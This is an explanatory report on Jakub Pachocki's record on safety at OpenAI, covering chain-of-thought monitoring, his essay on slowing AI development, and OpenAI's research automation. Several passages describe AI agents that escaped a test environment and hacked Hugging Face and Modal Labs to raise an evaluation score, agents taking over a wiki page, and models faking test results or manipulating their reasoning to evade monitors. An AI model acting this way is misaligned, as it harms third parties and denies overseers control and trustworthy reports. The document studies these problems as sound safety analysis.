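- Altman allegedly claimed that the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo, a later version, did not need a safety review.

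Sutskever included the last of these in his memo, on Murati's word. He later admitted he had not known whether Altman supported a review. Even so, the directors could not judge whether OpenAI was developing AI safely if they could not trust what its chief executive told them about safety reviews. *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI* (Farrow and Marantz, 2026) reports that Sutskever told another director that Altman should not be the one with "his finger on the button".

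This is good evidence that safety was one of Sutskever's concerns in November 2023, but weaker evidence about his departure in May 2024. He did not cite safety as a reason for leaving, either in his farewell post or when Musk's lawyer asked him directly, whereas Leike publicly resigned over OpenAI's priorities. The name of Sutskever's new company, Safe Superintelligence, suggests that he still wanted to work on safety, and he may have thought he could do that better elsewhere.

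#### Criticism of Pachocki

Almost all of this criticism was about OpenAI as a company or about Altman. Leike wrote about the leadership's priorities, and Hinton named Altman. Criticism of Pachocki is hard to find in the reactions from May 2024. He was not well known outside the field and had no public record of opposing safety work.

The worry about his appointment was more indirect. Sutskever had made alignment his main research focus, led a team devoted to it, and publicly committed himself to the control of superhuman AI. Pachocki was known for making models more capable and had not yet made a similar public commitment. That was a reason to ask what he would do as chief scientist, but it did not show that he cared less about the risks.

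Much of the loss had also happened before his appointment. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board in November 2023, when Sutskever also stopped working at the company. Before the crisis, the directors had considered several AI safety researchers for the board, including Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, while Altman generally proposed people with commercial start-up backgrounds, by Toner's account. None of the safety researchers was on the new initial board.

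### Where the readings part

In all three readings, Pachocki was already leading OpenAI's research when he became chief scientist. They differ on why Sutskever left. In OpenAI's account, he left to pursue a new idea. In another, he left because he had lost his position to Pachocki, and in the third, because he no longer trusted the company with AGI. Sutskever's sworn answer supports OpenAI's account, but he gave it in one sentence, and he could have had more than one of these motives. If he had lost both his influence and his trust in his boss, he would have had more reason to pursue a new idea elsewhere.

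The readings also differ on whether safety lost standing at OpenAI. The company said it was spreading the Superalignment team's work across its research groups, which could in principle have given that work more influence over the main models. Critics saw the team lose its leaders and its claim to a fixed share of computing power, with no comparable commitment to replace it. Who was right depends less on Sutskever's motives than on how much computing power safety researchers received afterwards and whether anyone senior was willing to delay a model on their advice.

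## Pachocki on safety as chief scientist

Pachocki had said little in public about the dangers of advanced AI when he became chief scientist. His record on the subject since then begins with the idea that developers can check what a reasoning model intends by reading its chain of thought.

### Chain-of-thought monitoring

Chain-of-thought monitoring means checking a model's chain of thought for signs of planned misbehavior. An automated monitor, often another AI model, reads the chain of thought and flags anything suspicious. The developer can then block the action, replace it with a safer one or investigate further.

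The method relies on OpenAI rewarding reasoning models for the final result while trying not to reward or penalise the steps in between. Suppose a model asked to repair a program writes in its reasoning that it will fake the test results instead. When only the result is rewarded, the model has no incentive to leave that sentence out. Penalising suspicious sentences as well would favour innocent wording whether or not the model stopped cheating, so a clean chain of thought would be little evidence that it had.

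This is also the main reason Pachocki gives for hiding o1-preview's chain of thought from users, who saw only a summary that the model generated. Once users can read the raw reasoning, a company comes under pressure to train it to look presentable. When OpenAI released the model in September 2024, it listed user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring as factors in the decision, without ranking them. Two years later, Pachocki wrote that monitoring had been the bigger priority throughout, and that a secondary reason was to prevent distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's output. That ranking relies on his word, but the 2024 post already contains the rule against such training: "we cannot train any policy compliance or user preferences onto the chain of thought."

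In July 2025 Pachocki was one of about 40 researchers from rival labs, universities and research institutes who published a joint paper on monitoring models' written reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) gives two reasons why this can work. First, a model needs to write out its reasoning on hard tasks. Today's language models pass information through a fixed number of layers for each token they produce, so a long series of dependent steps has to go through the written text, which serves as working memory. The text is usually readable because the models learned language from human writing. Second, models often state their intentions even on easier tasks that they could manage without written reasoning.

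The paper calls this opportunity fragile and warns that a model could still misbehave without showing it in its written reasoning. More reinforcement learning might make the reasoning drift away from readable English. Developers might train the reasoning to be shorter or more polite, and new designs might let models reason without words. The paper asks developers to measure how well they can monitor each model, publish the results and consider them before training or releasing it. If monitoring became harder during training, for example, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced tests of this kind five months later.

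Sutskever, Hinton and Schulman endorsed the paper, and Kokotajlo, one of OpenAI's critics, was a co-author. So many people put their names to it that it is weak evidence of Pachocki's own contribution. The rule against supervising the chain of thought is better evidence, because OpenAI stated it only four months after he took the job and applied it to its most important new models. The rule is also an example of OpenAI moving safety work into its research teams, as it had said it was doing when it dissolved the Superalignment team.

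### *An Alien Mind*

By September 2026, Pachocki was warning that the method was becoming less reliable. He published *An Alien Mind* on September 6, three days after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. He writes that internal results give him "a strong expectation" that progress could continue at its present speed into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building better ones. He is concerned that no one is prepared for the consequences.

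Pachocki divides alignment into goal alignment and value alignment. Goal alignment is whether an AI tries to accomplish the goal that someone has set it. Value alignment is whether it holds general principles and acts reasonably on them when its instructions conflict or the situation is unfamiliar. An agent that steals the answers to a test may be faithfully pursuing a high score, and only its values would stop it. He admits that the boundary between the two is blurry, since pursuing a goal properly means working out what the person wanted. But when he writes about the long-term importance of alignment, he means value alignment. The difficulty is generalisation, because smarter systems will face situations less and less like their training, and they need to keep human values "regardless of whether they believe they're under human supervision".

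Developers currently train for this in two ways. One is to reward aligned behaviour during reinforcement learning. A grader, usually an AI, compares the model's actions with a written specification and rewards those that fit it. Pachocki considers this very effective in the average case but brittle, because it depends on which situations the training covered. He cites the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents kept to a rule against tricking people into giving them access, but took other actions that were out of bounds and went against the spirit of their training.

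The other way draws on what a model learned from human writing in pretraining. Developers can add texts that encourage aligned behaviour, or steer the model towards the better-behaved characters in its training data. The effect tends to weaken under further training. If developers then push the model to achieve very hard objectives, it can learn motivated reasoning that still sounds principled but justifies whatever reaches the goal. Pachocki thinks recent security incidents involving another company's model probably showed this.

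Neither method comes with a guarantee, and nobody has a satisfactory theory of how models generalise. He therefore considers the ability to check the results arguably more important than the training methods themselves, which makes his assessment of chain-of-thought monitoring the most worrying part of the essay. OpenAI's ability to rely on it is "progressively diminishing", for three reasons:

- Newer models mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AI systems. OpenAI has to supervise many of those exchanges, which blurs the boundary around the part it leaves alone.
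- The models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and at manipulating it.
- Better pretraining has made them much smarter even when they write no reasoning at all, so a monitor sees less of what they can do.

Pachocki hopes to reverse some of this loss. OpenAI is studying how different training objectives interact and wants to train monitors that have access to a network's internal activity as well as its text. Even so, he expects confidence in monitoring to become a growing bottleneck for AI progress in general.

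He then gives what he considers the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. Models are becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, and some people will deliberately build or instruct agents to do harm. Defenders will need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents in real time and invent new protections. But he says this need must not become "an excuse for recklessness".

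Pachocki proposes speeding up work on alignment and monitoring, and coordinating a slowdown of AI development wherever that work falls behind. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety bars, which are standards a developer must meet before it may train or release a more capable model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and similar policies at other companies already set voluntary standards, and he wants them to become widely mandatory, with outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies enforcing them. He thinks no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue responsibly "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He does not say how much longer, or what test result would make OpenAI stop.

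### The break-in and the July letter

The Hugging Face attack had made these questions urgent. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and reached the open internet. The agents had hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the agents had communicated and collaborated beforehand, and that members of Congress demanded urgent action to find out what had happened and prevent a repeat.

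A week after the disclosure, Pachocki signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from employees of the leading AI companies. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reproduces the full text. The signatories ask the US government to back international work on technical and political tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development. The tools are for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signatories do not ask anyone to slow down now.

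The signatories of this modest request included people who had parted ways in 2024. Leike and Schulman signed, and Willison (2026), who counted 1,324 signatures by 2 August, also lists Sutskever and Pachocki. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. By one count in thezvi's post, about 3.3% of OpenAI's employees had signed on the first day, compared with 9.8% of Anthropic's. In its endorsement, OpenAI placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future". Six weeks later, Pachocki went considerably further in his essay.

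### OpenAI's figures on its own research

On the same day as the essay, OpenAI published measurements of how far it had automated its own work in *Research acceleration* (2026). By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, where an agent-workday is eight hours of an AI agent running. Before June the ratio had been below one. OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

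Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes the 3.1 figure as days of research output, but OpenAI measured how long the agents ran, not what they achieved. The agents also often needed help. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. High-level planning made up very little of the work researchers gave the agents. The figures therefore show heavy use of agents and probably faster research, but they don't show that research became three or four times as fast.

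The two posts are in tension. Constantin (2026) writes in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* that the case for a slowdown arrived "with the numbers against it". OpenAI acknowledged that it did not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and that rapid self-improvement was not necessarily an outcome to pursue. Yet it was making "strong progress" towards the system that would bring full recursive self-improvement closer.

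#### How much did OpenAI slow down?

The same post has the best evidence that OpenAI will hold back a model for safety reasons. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down a service it used for training. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Some work resumed under stricter controls and some stayed paused. Most experiments with Astra-class models during those weeks tested safety and security improvements.

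OpenAI said the two-week pause applied to one kind of training on one group of models, but press reports made it sound broader. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety, and TechSpot (2026) ran the headline *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms*.

On 7 August OpenAI restricted Astra again because early evidence suggested that it might have critical hacking abilities under the Preparedness Framework. Computing power for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week. But OpenAI reports that the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. Those percentages imply that the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI concluded that debates about the pace of AI should cover what happens to computing power freed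 by new controls.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the new restrictions. According to Kahn, it was the first model the company had rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk. In the same week, evidence emerged that another group of OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki page and that the company had not disclosed the takeover.

OpenAI did interrupt the training of its most important model, which critics in 2024 had doubted it would do. But it did so after a serious security failure rather than in response to a warning from its safety researchers. The post also gives no figure for the share of computing power that goes to alignment research, the main question in the dispute over the Superalignment team.

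### Objections to the essay

Kahn finds an argument in *An Alien Mind* circular because Pachocki's answer to the dangers of powerful AI is to build more powerful AI, yet he also wants the industry to slow down. Pachocki would reply that models built for defence have to be safe too, since he wants confidence in safety to limit all scaling. That resolves the contradiction in most cases. The contradiction remains if attackers obtain a model so strong that defenders could match it only with one they cannot reliably monitor, and Pachocki gives no rule for that case.

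His remarks on self-improvement show a similar tension. He writes that OpenAI steers its research in that direction because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier, but that greatly accelerating the field is not necessarily the right thing for researchers to do collectively. It is coherent to compete while wanting the whole field to slow down, but much of the slowdown he wants then depends on his competitors, although he promises that OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed".

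In his reply, *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, Mowshowitz calls the essay probably the best account of the situation from inside a major lab, but insists that the words must lead to action. He suggests that OpenAI turn its statements about slowing or stopping into binding commitments under SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, and similar laws. Pachocki also calls for mandatory safety bars, and some of his colleagues share the concern about relying on voluntary action. Micah Carroll, who works on preparedness for self-improvement at OpenAI, welcomed voluntary slowdowns but wrote that it was "hard to rely on all actors to do them as necessary".

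Mowshowitz also disputes Pachocki's statement that Astra is "significantly better aligned" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and would have preferred a precise measure. Three days after the essay, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety document, that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

He disagrees more deeply with the plan to have AI do alignment research, which he calls the worst possible plan. It is older than Pachocki's tenure, since the Superalignment team under Sutskever and Leike also set out to build an automated alignment researcher. The plan requires people to trust the AI researcher before they have solved the problem it is supposed to solve. Pachocki's answer is to proceed in steps, with people staying involved and developers building up a documented safety case for each more capable system.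 This is reasonable as long as people can check each step, but Pachocki himself has explained why checking is getting harder.

A Chinese commentary makes the same point and adds a political one. Huxiu's *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026, roughly "We must not let Silicon Valley's talk of braking AI scare us") argues that a slowdown would favor the companies calling for it, which have the most computing power and capital. It would protect their lead, and those behind would never catch up. The commentary says international coordination, outside audits and mandatory standards would become barriers to entry, as export controls on chip-making already have. It does not accuse Pachocki of bad faith, and says the effect would be the same if he were entirely sincere.

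He does not discuss this objection in the essay, beyond asking governments to make international coordination a top priority. The strength of the objection depends on the kind of slowdown. A freeze on everyone's progress would preserve the current ranking, while a safety standard that applies above a certain level of capability would stop the leader first and let others catch up to that level. But Chinese developers would still have good reason to distrust the standard if American companies and agencies wrote it and chose the auditors.

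Huxiu also criticises OpenAI over o1-preview's hidden reasoning. Since that release, outsiders have had to rely on OpenAI's account of what its models are thinking, and on its claim that monitoring is getting worse. Pachocki's reason for hiding the text justifies keeping it from ordinary users, but it is weaker for independent auditors, who could read the text without creating pressure to train it. He does favour outside enforcement of safety bars.

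### OpenAI since September 2026

Within days of the essay, Altman talked at a staff meeting about coordinating a voluntary safety pause with rival labs, Siddiqui (2026) reported on 11 September in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, citing Bloomberg. OpenAI also stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, but did so to save computing power for existing customers. By early December there was no public sign that the labs had agreed on a pause, and OpenAI had released another model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

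The results on behaviour are more encouraging. In early December the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One test measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, and covers 20 models. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, cheating in 0.8% of runs. Three other OpenAI models came next, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 at 4.1% each, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

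These figures are somewhat credible because an outside company produced them and keeps its test items private. They measure cheating to get a better score, which OpenAI's agents did in July, so a low rate is relevant to the failure that prompted the pause. But ordinary tasks are very different from the hard, unfamiliar situations that worry Pachocki, and a low rate does not show whether developers could detect the remaining cases by reading the model's reasoning.

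Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety when the July letter came out, signed it. Who leads alignment research is less clear. Schulman left within months of taking on that role in 2024, and Joshua Achiam, who also signed the letter, was no longer head of mission alignment when it came out. Pachocki now calls alignment "the core problem in AI research", and the first of the three priorities he and Altman have set for OpenAI is to build an automated AI researcher and work with it on that problem.
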